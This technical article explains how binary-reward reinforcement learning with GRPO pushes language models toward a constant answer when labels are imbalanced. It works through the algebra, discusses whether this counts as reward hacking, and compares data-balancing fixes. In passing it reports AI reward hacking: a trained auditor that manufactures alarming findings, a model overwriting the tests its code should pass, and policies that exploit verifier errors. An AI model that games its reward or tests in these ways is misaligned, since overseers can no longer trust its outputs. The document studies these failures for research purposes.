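# Constant answers as reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models, and balancing the training data as a fix

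## Right-or-wrong rewards and what counts as a constant answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try a task, scoring each try, and making the higher-scoring tries more likely next time. For language models it usually comes late in training, after the model has learned to write well-formed responses. On many tasks the score is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model trained with this kind of score sometimes ends up giving the same answer to every question. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Most of the solutions in their training data were wrong, and the model tended to answer "False" to all of them. They attributed this to the imbalance, balanced the data, and described the failure as reward hacking, the usual term for earning reward without doing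 what the developers wanted.

How much balancing the training data helps depends on how the reward affects the model and on what went wrong, so this section explains both first.

### From a reward to a change in the model

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and a response sampled from it is called a *rollout*. A rollout may contain pages of reasoning, but a *binary reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. When a program computes that reward by checking the final answer against a known one, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check ignores the steps that led to the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

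A bare reward does not tell the training algorithm which way to push, since a 1 on a question that the policy always gets right is no news. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments in this field, gets its point of comparison by asking the same question several times. It samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes for each rollout an *advantage*:

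advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then raises the probability of tokens (the word pieces a model writes) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A cap limits how far each step can move a token's probability, typically to about 20% either way, and many teams also penalize the model for drifting from its starting version.

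Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works through a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Some teams use rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages. Other teams, including Yang and Guo's, leave out the division, which would halve the advantages in this group. This changes the size of the update but not its direction, so *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) can treat both forms in one proof.

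Suppose the question in Verma's group was true-or-false and the correct answer was "False". The update makes "False" more likely on this prompt. The same weights produce the answers to all other prompts, so "False" may become a little more likely there too. The policy might have improved its reasoning or learned a general tendency to end with "False", and either would earn the same reward on this prompt.

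A group gives GRPO no training signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward, because each reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this for both all-right and all-wrong groups. Such *uniform groups* are common when only a few answers are possible. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, counted them on a task with two possible answers, predicting whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. They sampled eight rollouts per training example just before reinforcement learning began. All eight were right on 69.5% of the examples and wrong on 8.6%, so the policy could learn from only the remaining 21.9%.

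### The same answer whatever the prompt

A *constant answer* is the same final answer given whatever the prompt says, with or without reasoning before it. Written reasoning does not prove that the answer depends on it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models whose training reward quickly reached its ceiling gave correct answers after chains of reasoning that did not justify them. A single response cannot reveal a constant answer, because constancy is a property of the policy across many prompts. Detecting it requires giving the model prompts with different correct answers and checking whether the final answer changes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, used a similar check, counting the distinct final answers in each training batch of mathematics problems. As accuracy collapsed, the count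 dropped until the model was giving the same answer across whole batches and from one batch to the next.

Researchers often use the word "collapse" for this, and they use it for several other things as well.

A long run of identical answers may be correct. If forty solutions in a row contain errors, a good judge outputs "False" forty times. To distinguish it from a judge that always outputs "False", we need a prompt whose correct answer is "True".

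A policy can also strongly favor one answer without always giving it. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient would be readmitted. When they left out the step that balances the two outcomes, the model predicted readmission for 6% of patients, while the true rate was 22%. Such a model can find at most 6 of every 22 readmissions, or only about 27%. They write "collapsed" in one place and "nearly collapses" in another. The second is accurate, because the model's answer still varies from patient to patient.

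Training can also reduce variety among correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a toy setting where three different tokens all count as correct. Even when the three start out equally likely, chance gives one a few more samples than the others. Each sample of a correct token earns the same advantage, so the token with more samples gains probability faster, is sampled even more often, and eventually crowds out the other two. The total probability of a correct response stays high throughout, so accuracy does not suffer, whereas a constant answer is wrong on every prompt that calls for a different one.

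Finally, a policy can break down into meaningless text. Verma warns that too large an update on one batch can cause a breakdown from which the policy never recovers. This failure is easier to notice than a constant answer, because the reward drops when a checker finds no right answer in the text, while a constant answer is well formed and continues to be rewarded.

### What accuracy hides

How much reward a constant answer earns depends on *class imbalance*, which means that some correct answers are more common than others among the prompts. The most common correct answer is the *majority class*. For example, if the correct answer is "False" for 75 of 100 prompts and "True" for the other 25, "False" is the majority class, and a model that always answers "False" is right on 75 prompts.

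*Accuracy* is the share of prompts answered correctly, so a policy that always says "False" scores 75% when "False" is the correct answer to 75% of the prompts. With rewards of 1 and 0, its average reward is also 0.75, which can look respectable on a training curve. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on each class. This policy gets 100% on the "False" prompts and 0% on the "True" ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The *F1* score of a class is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is how often the class's answer is correct when the policy gives it, and recall is how often the policy gives that answer when it is correct. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores over the classes.

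The table compares the constant policy with a policy that bases its answers on the prompts and gets 72% of each class right, and with a coin toss. The counts for the coin toss are expected values.

| Policy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 on "True" | F1 on "False" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "False" | 75% | 50% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Reads the prompt, 72% right on each class | 72% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
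| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The policy that can do the task earns less reward than the one that ignores the prompt. This is an old problem in the statistics of classification. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites warnings about the deceptively high accuracy of trivial majority predictors from long before anyone trained language models this way. Balanced accuracy exposes the problem because a constant answer scores only 50%, but a coin flip gets the same score. Identifying a constant answer therefore also requires counting how often the policy gave each answer.

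### Is it reward hacking?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the goal, leads to poor performance on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but earns reward only for the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true reward is higher for cleaning two rooms than one. Formally, a pair of reward functions is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

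The table contains such a pair of policies if the proxy is accuracy on the 75/25 mix and the true reward is balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to rewarding a correct "True" three times as much as a correct "False". Moving from the policy that reads the prompt to the one that always says "False" raises the proxy from 72% to 75% and lowers the true reward from 72% to 50%. Constant answers can be called reward hacking because the measured reward rises while the model loses the ability that the developers wanted. Ye and colleagues also use the term for their collapsing runs, and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists convergence on reward-maximizing templates regardless of the input as one form of hacking.

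One argument against calling this reward hacking is that every reward was correct. A policy that answers "False" on every prompt is scored as 75% correct, which is its real accuracy. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), by contrast, the checker that assigns the reward makes mistakes. In one set of GRPO runs there, the share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were really correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. *COPO* (2025) uses similar reasoning when it rewards only correctness to help reduce the risk of hacking. On this view, the policy has so far learned only the base rate, that is, how often each answer is right. Skalse's definition supports the objection if the true reward is accuracy on the same mix of prompts, because the proxy and the true reward are then the same function.

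The disagreement is therefore about what the true reward is. The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* treats reward hacking as a joint property of a model, the reward it trained on, and the reward its developers would have wanted. The post distinguishes this from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests that its code should pass. A model can give a constant answer without cheating in this way.

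*Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds the condition that reward hacking must leave the optimized policy with a lower true reward than the policy before optimization. Under this definition, a model that ends training at 50% balanced accuracy has hacked its reward if it started at 60%, but not if it started at 50%. In the second case, training failed to improve the model but did not make it worse.

For Yang and Guo's judge, at least, "reward hacking" is a fair name for constant answers because they defeat the judge's intended use, even though every single reward was correct. The judge is a *verifier*, a model that judges whether a response is correct, and it scores each candidate solution by the share of critiques of that solution that end in "True". The system then takes a vote among the candidate answers, weighting each solution by its score plus 0.15. If every critique ends in "False", all scores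 are zero, every solution has a weight of 0.15, and the weighted vote becomes the plain majority vote that the verifier was meant to improve on. The system can also decline to answer when the winning answer's score falls below a threshold. If all scores are zero, it would decline every time with any threshold above zero.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from cases where the reward may be reasonable but the training environment leaves a shortcut open, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Constant answers fit the second category. The usual fix for such cases is to change the environment, and balancing the prompts is one way to do that.

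### A trap, or the best policy available

With correct labels and prompts that contain enough information, a policy could in principle earn close to 1.0 on the 75/25 mix. Always answering "False" earns only 0.75, but once a policy does so, it is hard for training to change it. Each group of rollouts is then either all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero, and no rollout earns a reward for answering "True". Being stuck at a suboptimal reward does not rule out calling the behavior reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues note that not all known examples of reward hacking are optimal under the proxy, and that convergence to suboptimal policies is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning.

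In other settings, always giving the same answer is an optimal policy. In the runs of Ye and colleagues, for example, the model is rewarded for matching the most common answer among its own rollouts, so a constant answer earns the maximum reward on every prompt.

The same can happen with correct labels when the prompts contain too little information, because the policy with the highest expected accuracy gives each prompt its most probable answer. When a discharge summary indicates a 40% chance of readmission, "no readmission" still has the higher expected reward. If no summary indicates a chance above 50%, answering "no readmission" for every patient maximizes the expected reward. The best system that Zhou and colleagues built reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.642 on that task, so many of the summaries presumably leave the outcome uncertain.

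When a policy is in the trap, the reward already favors reading the prompt, but the policy lacks rollouts that would show this. When the constant answer is the best policy, better optimization only makes the model reach it sooner, so the developers have to change the reward or the mix of prompts.

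## Why a constant answer pays: the calculation

Whether a constant answer is the best policy available or one that training gets stuck on depends on how unequal the labels are and how well the policy can already infer the correct answer from the prompts. Simple algebra shows how these two factors trade off when questions have two possible answers. The calculation covers only the final answer of each response and assumes that every label is correct.

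### The reward for ignoring the prompt

Let s be the share of training prompts whose correct answer is "False". A policy that always says "False" earns an average reward of s. A policy that reads the prompt and is right with probability a, whichever answer is correct, earns

s·a + (1 − s)·a = a

The constant answer therefore earns more as long as a is below s. This is why the 72% accurate policy in the earlier table earned less than always answering "False" when 75% of the labels were "False". If 90% of the labels were "False", even a policy with 89% accuracy would earn less. A model that starts out weak at the task is the most likely to have an accuracy below s.

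At s = 1 the constant answer is always correct, and some training environments start out close to this. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. If every investigated model has one, "there is something wrong here" is always correct. Under two early rewards, one of them binary, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then switched to a reward that compares two investigations, and found that they also had to mix in harmless models to keep false alarms rare. This case is similar to the true-or-false case but not identical, because a judge's comparison of two long investigations depends on much more than one word.

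### Two ways to earn more

Comparing the two policies shows which one gets more reward, but training moves in small steps and may never reach either. Each step depends on the slope, which is how fast the reward rises when the policy changes a little in some direction.

Let the policy say "False" with probability t on prompts whose answer is "False", and with probability f on prompts whose answer is "True". Then

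expected reward = s·t + (1 − s)·(1 − f)

A language model turns internal scores into probabilities. For two answers, those scores are naturally measured in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. When the log-odds rise by a small amount, the probability rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

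Now suppose an update raises the log-odds of "False" equally on all prompts. Call this the shared shift. The expected reward changes at the rate

s·t(1 − t) − (1 − s)·f(1 − f)

The first term is the gain on the "False" prompts and the second is the loss on the "True" ones. If s = 0.75 and the policy is right 60% of the time on each class, then t = 0.6, f = 0.4, and the rate is 0.75 × 0.24 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.12. With equal numbers of "True" and "False" prompts (s = 0.5), the rate is zero.

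The policy could also raise the log-odds of "False" on the "False" prompts and lower them on the "True" ones, which means learning to tell the classes apart. In that direction both terms are gains:

s·t(1 − t) + (1 − s)·f(1 − f) = 0.24

This slope is twice as steep as the slope for the shared shift. Moving one unit of log-odds in this direction raises the reward from 0.60 to 0.80, while one unit of shared shift raises it only to 0.69. If the model could move equally easily in both directions, it would learn the task.

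The shared shift is easier to learn than telling the classes apart, because it is one change that works on all prompts at once, and every rollout in the batch contributes evidence about it. Telling the classes apart requires finding something in the content of the prompts that predicts the answer. In an extreme case, a model has one adjustable number that shifts all prompts together, plus a separate adjustable number for each of 1,000 prompts. Gradient ascent, the method behind these updates, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the average reward. The shared number moves at a rate of 0.12, and each separate number at 0.24 ÷ 1,000, because it affects only one prompt in a thousand. The shared number therefore moves 500 times faster, although its slope was half as steep.

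A real model does better than this because many prompts share features it can use. Suppose one feature favors the correct answer on every prompt, and raising its weight by one unit moves the log-odds toward that answer by c. The update to the weight is then proportional to 0.24c, and the resulting change in the log-odds to 0.24c². The shared shift is faster than learning from this feature when 0.24c² is less than 0.12, or when c is below about 0.71. So the model can escape the constant answer if it already has a strong, relevant feature when training starts. A reader of the blog post *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* similarly suggests in a comment that reinforcement learning on varied environments might favor generally applicable patterns, if what the model learns about them in one environment transfers to the others. Always answering "False" is among the most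 generally applicable patterns.

The next table follows the shared shift from the same starting point, with 75% "False" labels.

| Shift in log-odds | "False" on "False" prompts | "False" on "True" prompts | Expected reward | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 0.69 | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 0.73 | 54% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 0.74 | 52% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 0.749 | 50% |

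The reward rises and the balanced accuracy falls at every step. The shift also reduces the slope toward telling the classes apart. At a shift of 3, that slope has dropped from 0.24 to about 0.04, because the factor p(1 − p) is now small on both kinds of prompt. Whichever of the two directions gets ahead slows the other down.

### The same pull in the language of population genetics

Several groups have recently used tools from evolutionary biology to describe how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning. Their descriptions apply well to a tendency to answer "False".

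*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how common a trait becomes under selection. In the paper's toy model, the change in a trait's frequency from one step to the next equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies a response's weight. For a small update that favors right responses over wrong ones, this change depends on the covariance between having the trait and being right. In the example above, 55% of all rollouts have the trait of answering "False", 60% are right and 45% are both, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.12. This equals the slope of the shared shift exactly because the policy is equally accurate on both classes. Answering "False" earned no reward in itself, but it spread because it tended to occur in responses that were right.

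The toy model keeps the reward probabilities fixed and varies the link between the trait and response quality. The reward curve is the same in every setting, but the trait's frequency changes differently, so the reward curve alone cannot show which traits are spreading during training.

How common a behavior is at the start also affects how fast it grows. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviors change during GRPO from two quantities. The first, π, is the share of rollouts that show the behavior after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses, before reinforcement learning). The second, g, is the number of within-group standard deviations by which the behavior's rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The behavior's log-odds grow in proportion to g·π(1 − π). The report applies this to behaviors relevant to alignment, not to constant answers, but the formula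 has the same form as the one above. For a policy that cannot tell the prompts apart at all, t equals f, and the slope of the shared shift becomes (2s − 1)·t(1 − t). With the same g, a tendency present in 1% of rollouts grows about 25 times more slowly than one present in half of them. A model that already leans toward "False" therefore has a head start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies the same dependence on the starting point under the name "rich-get-richer dynamics".

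Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is the most general attempt so far to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It introduces a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The paper focuses mainly on misaligned traits, where arguments about what training favors are now mostly qualitative. Constant answers are a much easier case, because the pressure can be calculated from the three numbers s, t and f.

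### When "False" is the best answer to every prompt

The policy in the example is right 60% of the time on each class. This can happen in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions.

In the first case, the policy answers "False" with probability 0.6 on every "False" prompt and 0.4 on every "True" prompt. This policy already separates the classes perfectly, but it answers too randomly. It would be right every time if it always gave its more probable answer. Learning to give a constant answer would then keep the policy from the reward of 1.0 it could otherwise reach.

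In the second case, the policy's estimate of the answer is right for 60% of prompts and wrong for 40%, and the policy has no way to distinguish the two groups. Out of 100 prompts, 25 have the answer "True", and the estimate is "True" for 15 of these. The estimate is also "True" for 30 of the 75 "False" prompts. So the estimate is "True" for 45 prompts, and the correct answer to 30 of them is "False". Even on these 45 prompts, answering "False" is right two times out of three.

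Bayes' rule gives the general condition for answering "True". Before the model reads a prompt, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of "False". An impression of "True" is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely on a "True" prompt as on a "False" one. This figure is the *likelihood ratio*. Dividing the prior odds by it leaves odds of 2 to 1, still in favor of "False". "True" is the better answer only if the likelihood ratio is above 3. An impression that is right with probability a has a likelihood ratio of a/(1 − a), which exceeds 3 only if a is above 0.75. The comparison of rewards gives the same threshold.

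With evidence this weak, always answering "False" is the best policy available. But average accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the evidence is this weak on every prompt. A model that is right 60% of the time overall may be guessing on most prompts and nearly certain on a few. On those few, the evidence can easily exceed 3 to 1, and the best policy is to answer "True" whenever it points that way. One way to look for such prompts before training is to sample the model several times on each prompt, select those where it answers "True" most consistently, and check whether it is right on more than half of them.

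### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

So far the slopes describe an algorithm that raises the plain average reward. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing p(1 − p) by this leaves √(p(1 − p)), and the pull of the shared shift becomes

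s·√(t(1 − t)) − (1 − s)·√(f(1 − f))

In the running example, this is 0.245, still half the 0.490 for telling the classes apart, because t(1 − t) and f(1 − f) are equal.

The division matters more when the policy is much better on one class than on the other. Suppose a policy says "False" on 92% of rollouts for "False" prompts and on 60% for "True" prompts. Its average reward is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the constant answer. Without the division, the pull of the shared shift is 0.75 × 0.0736 − 0.25 × 0.24 = −0.005, slightly away from "False". With the division, it is +0.08, toward "False", even though moving that way lowers the average reward. These figures hold for large groups. In groups of eight, the pull with the division is about +0.02, still toward "False".

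Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the penalty for rare errors. When seven of eight rollouts are right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the one wrong rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. On the majority prompts, where the policy is nearly always right, the rare wrong rollouts are those that answer "True", and GRPO sharply lowers their probability.

For large groups, GRPO with the division increases the average of 2·arcsin(√p) rather than the average of p. This function is steeper near p = 0 and p = 1 than in between. On this measure, a policy that answers every prompt correctly with the same probability a scores higher than always saying "False" at s = 0.75 only when a is above about 85%, compared with 75% on plain average reward.

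The division worsens the problem in such cases, but a policy can collapse without it. Yang and Guo's team left it out, and their judge still gradually came to answer "False" to everything.

### How the policy gets stuck

Suppose the policy now outputs "False" with probability 0.99 on every prompt, and each group has eight rollouts. The chance that all eight are "False" is 0.99⁸, or 92%. The rollouts in such a group all get the same reward, whatever the correct answer is, so the group gives no training signal.

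Per 1,000 prompts, of which 750 have the answer "False", this works out as follows:

| Correct answer | All eight say "False" | At least one says "True" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" (750 prompts) | 692 groups, all right | 58 groups |
| "True" (250 prompts) | 231 groups, all wrong | 19 groups |

The policy most needs correcting on the 231 all-wrong groups, but it learns nothing from them. Only 77 groups carry any signal, and most of that signal pushes the policy the wrong way. GRPO makes the stray "True" less likely in the 58 groups where it was a mistake, and more likely, with equal force, in the 19 where it was right. Overall, the pushes against saying "True" outnumber those in favor by three to one. The 19 groups help only if the model learns to distinguish their prompts from the other 58.

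Larger groups are more likely to include a rare answer. Sampling 64 rollouts per prompt reduces the share of uniform groups from 92% to 53%, but requires eight times as much sampling. If the policy answers "False" 99.9% of the time, however, 94% of groups are still uniform at that size.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* states the threshold in general form. With K rollouts per prompt, an answer whose probability is far below 1/K will probably not appear in the group. It then gets no direct signal, and its probability falls whenever the update raises that of another answer. The paper's toy experiment, mentioned earlier for its three interchangeable correct answers, makes the whole process visible, because the policy has only 20 possible outputs and the experimenters can read off every probability at every step. They trained it for 300 steps from three starting points, with five runs each:

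- When the three correct outputs started at 4:2:1, the favorite won in all five runs.
- When they started at 1.5:1.2:1, the favorite still won every time, though the final distribution was less concentrated.
- When they started equal, one output came to dominate in every run, but which one varied. The first won three times and the other two once each.

In the paper's theory, the log-ratio between two correct outputs grows in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. This resembles Pólya's urn, where drawing a ball of one color adds more balls of that color.

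In that experiment, one prompt had several right answers, and nothing in the reward opposed the drift. A true-or-false prompt has only one right answer, and the reward does correct the policy as long as a rollout with that answer is sampled. The threshold still applies: below it, a correct answer disappears for lack of samples, however high its reward would have been. The result from the runs with equal starting points also applies in one special case, when the labels are balanced and the policy cannot tell the prompts apart. The slope of the shared shift is then zero at every value of t, so nothing pushes the policy toward a constant answer or stops it from drifting into one by chance.

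### What can still move a policy that is stuck

When every advantage in a group is zero, only terms that do not depend on the reward can change the policy. The most common one is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty is usually a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

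For a policy that says "False" with the same probability q on every prompt, the balance between reward and penalty has a simple solution. Raising q raises the average reward at the rate s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. The penalty grows at β times the distance that the log-odds have moved. The two cancel when

log-odds of q = starting log-odds + (2s − 1)/β

Start from a coin toss with 75% "False" labels. At β = 0.1 the log-odds settle at 5, which is 99.3% "False". In groups of eight, about 95% would be uniform. At β = 1 they settle at 0.5, or 62% "False". To keep the policy at or below 90%, β has to be at least 0.23. (This uses the plain reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the balance.)

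A weak penalty therefore leaves the policy almost constant, while a strong one preserves enough "True" rollouts for the policy to learn from. At β = 0.23, a penalty on the final answer alone would still let a policy that could separate the classes perfectly reach about 99% accuracy. But a drift penalty normally covers the reasoning tokens as well, and learning to tell the classes apart may require large changes there. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting model, which would not help if that model already said "False" 95% of the time.

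Evidence on how the penalty works in practice is limited. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports experiments run without the penalty (β = 0) to isolate the effect of the reward. It cites Gai and colleagues (2025), who found that training with the penalty still amplified the starting model's preferences among correct answers, so the usual penalty does not guarantee variety.

Another term that still has an effect in uniform groups is an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for spreading probability over many outputs. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* argues against it because, in a group where every answer is right, only the bonus still changes the policy, and it moves probability onto wrong answers. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best setting raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries by only 0.19 percentage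 points on average. The bonus could help a policy stuck on "False" by moving some probability onto "True". This can bring back the rollouts from which the policy might learn, but the bonus pushes toward "True" on all prompts alike, so the policy still has to learn from the reward which prompts call for that answer.

### One reward for several answers

Some tasks require several answers in one response and give a reward of 1 only if all of them are right. Suppose a response must answer five independent yes-or-no items, and "yes" is correct for each item 90% of the time. Answering "yes" five times earns an average reward of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. A policy that reads the items and is right on 85% of the "yes" items and 85% of the "no" items earns 0.85⁵ = 0.44. On single items the averages would be 0.90 and 0.85, so the all-or-nothing reward roughly triples the gap.

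| Share of "yes" per item | Constant "yes", one item | Constant "yes", all five | 85% accurate reader, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that reads the items still earns more than one that always answers "yes" exactly when its accuracy on each item exceeds the share of items whose correct answer is "yes". When the items are split evenly, this reward even protects against constant answers, because answering "yes" to all five items is right on only 3% of prompts.

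However, it makes gradual improvement harder when the items are lopsided. A policy that says "yes" to everything and then learns to answer one item perfectly raises its reward from 0.59 to 0.66, a gain of 0.07. With a separate reward for that item, the gain would be 0.10. If the policy learns the item to only 85% accuracy, its reward falls from 0.59 to 0.56.

Lock-in is also more severe. A rollout earns the reward only if all five answers are right. If the policy says "yes" with probability 0.99 on each item, this happens about once in 100 rollouts on a prompt where exactly one item calls for "no". With groups of eight rollouts, 7% of such prompts would produce at least one correct response. Where two items call for "no", fewer than one group in a thousand would. Prompts with two or more "no" items make up 8% of the data, and the policy would learn practically nothing from them.

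Assuming independence can understate the reward for a constant answer, because labels within one response often go together, for example when a text that meets one criterion tends to meet the others. If all five were "yes" on 90% of prompts and all five "no" on the rest, the constant answer would earn 0.90 instead of 0.59, although the share of "yes" on each item is the same. To calculate what a constant answer would earn under an all-or-nothing reward, developers have to count how often the most common complete set of answers occurs.

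## What balancing changes, and what it distorts

Always answering "False" pays as long as the share of "False" prompts exceeds the accuracy that the policy can reach by reading them. The obvious remedy is to make both answers count equally. If 750 of 1,000 training prompts have the answer "False" and 250 have the answer "True", developers can do this in four ways:

| Method | "False" prompts per pass | "True" prompts per pass | Main drawback |
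|---|---|---|---|
| Drop majority prompts (*undersampling*) | 250 | 250 | 500 prompts go unused |
| Repeat minority prompts (*oversampling*) | 750 | 250, three times each | The policy may memorize the repeated ones |
| Weight by class | 750, weight 2/3 | 250, weight 2 | Updates become noisier |
| Write new minority prompts | 750 | 250 old, 500 new | The new prompts may look different |

The weights are each class's target share divided by its actual share, 0.5 ÷ 0.75 for "False" and 0.5 ÷ 0.25 for "True".

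Standard GRPO cancels a weight placed on the reward, because it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. All rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, so the weight multiplies all their rewards by the same number. Doubling the rewards, for example, doubles both the distances and the standard deviation, which leaves the result unchanged. Developers who keep the division therefore have to weight the advantage instead. Park, Kim and Ro (2026) did this in *TARS* when they trained a vision-language model to identify animal species and crop pests, some of them rare in the training data.

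### The same objective, with different noise

As before, let t be the probability of "False" on "False" prompts and f the probability of "False" on "True" prompts. With the weights from the table, the expected reward is

0.75 × 2/3 × t + 0.25 × 2 × (1 − f) = 0.5·t + 0.5·(1 − f)

This is balanced accuracy, and drawing equal numbers of prompts from each class gives the same expression without weights. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that this equivalence also holds for other objectives and that the expected update is the same. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the measure of success on each prompt, but weighting and resampling still give the classes equal influence. The two methods differ if training includes a drift penalty. Park and colleagues leave the penalty unweighted, so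 it has less influence on prompts with large weights, whereas repeating a prompt also repeats its penalty.

Weighting and resampling differ more in how much individual updates vary. According to the variance formula of An and colleagues, if single prompts from both classes produce updates of similar size before weighting, the average squared update is 1.33 times as large with weighting as with resampling at a 75/25 class split, 5.3 times as large at 95/5, and about 25 times as large at 99/1. Weighting enlarges the updates from rare prompts but doesn't make those prompts appear more often. With eight prompts per update, the number Park and colleagues used, two thirds of the batches under weighting would contain no prompt from a class with a 5% share.

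An and colleagues demonstrate the danger of large weights on a function with one adjustable number and two minima, one better than the other. The group of examples that favors the better minimum should count for 60% but makes up only 10% of the sample, so each of its examples has a weight of 6. A weighted run that started next to the better minimum jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while a resampled run stayed near the better one. The function is much simpler than a language model, but rare, oversized updates can also occur when training language models.

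Resampling also creates problems. Oversampling repeats prompts, which is less wasteful in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training because the policy writes new rollouts each time. But once the policy has memorized the answer, all its rollouts are right and it learns nothing from further repetition. Undersampling discards information. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it on classifiers built from decision trees. On a dataset with 34 minority examples among 2,417, undersampling left about 50 examples for training, and the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the lost data, but the control experiment does not establish that, because its small training set was also balanced and therefore had the same wrong base rate.

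Park and colleagues compared balanced sampling with their weighting inside GRPO. On all four of their datasets, sampling did better on the rarest classes but worse overall. On squirrel species, for example, accuracy on the rarest classes was 52.4% with sampling and 48.4% with weighting, while overall accuracy was 62.0% with sampling and 62.7% with weighting. The weights also depend on how often the model got each class wrong before reinforcement learning, and they never fall below 1, so these results don't purely reflect the difference between sampling and weighting.

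Neither reweighting nor repeating prompts can extract a signal from a group of identical answers. Every advantage in such a group is zero, and multiplying it by a weight leaves it zero. Repeating a prompt does give the policy more chances to produce a mixed group. If the policy outputs "False" 99% of the time, visiting a prompt three times instead of once raises the chance that at least one group of eight contains a "True" from 8% to 21%.

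Equal numbers of prompts also do not guarantee equal numbers of useful groups, so Zhou and colleagues balance twice. They oversample each class, discard the uniform groups, and then keep the same number of remaining groups per class. If a class has too few left, they fill its quota with random draws from that class. The order matters because discarding uniform groups from an unbalanced pool can leave a batch still dominated by the majority class.

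### A push away from the constant answer

With C equally common answers, a constant answer earns an average reward of 1/C, which is 50% for two answers, 25% for four and 10% for ten. A policy that uses the prompts only has to beat this average, so it is much more likely to earn more reward than a constant answer from the start of training.

Balance also changes the direction of the shared shift, the update that makes one answer more likely on all prompts at once. Suppose a policy says "yes" with probability 0.9 on prompts whose answer is "yes" and 0.4 on prompts whose answer is "no". It leans toward "yes", but it can partly tell the two apart. Using the slope from the earlier calculation, the pull toward "yes" is

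- with 75% "yes" prompts: 0.75 × 0.09 − 0.25 × 0.24 = +0.0075
- with equal shares: 0.5 × 0.09 − 0.5 × 0.24 = −0.075

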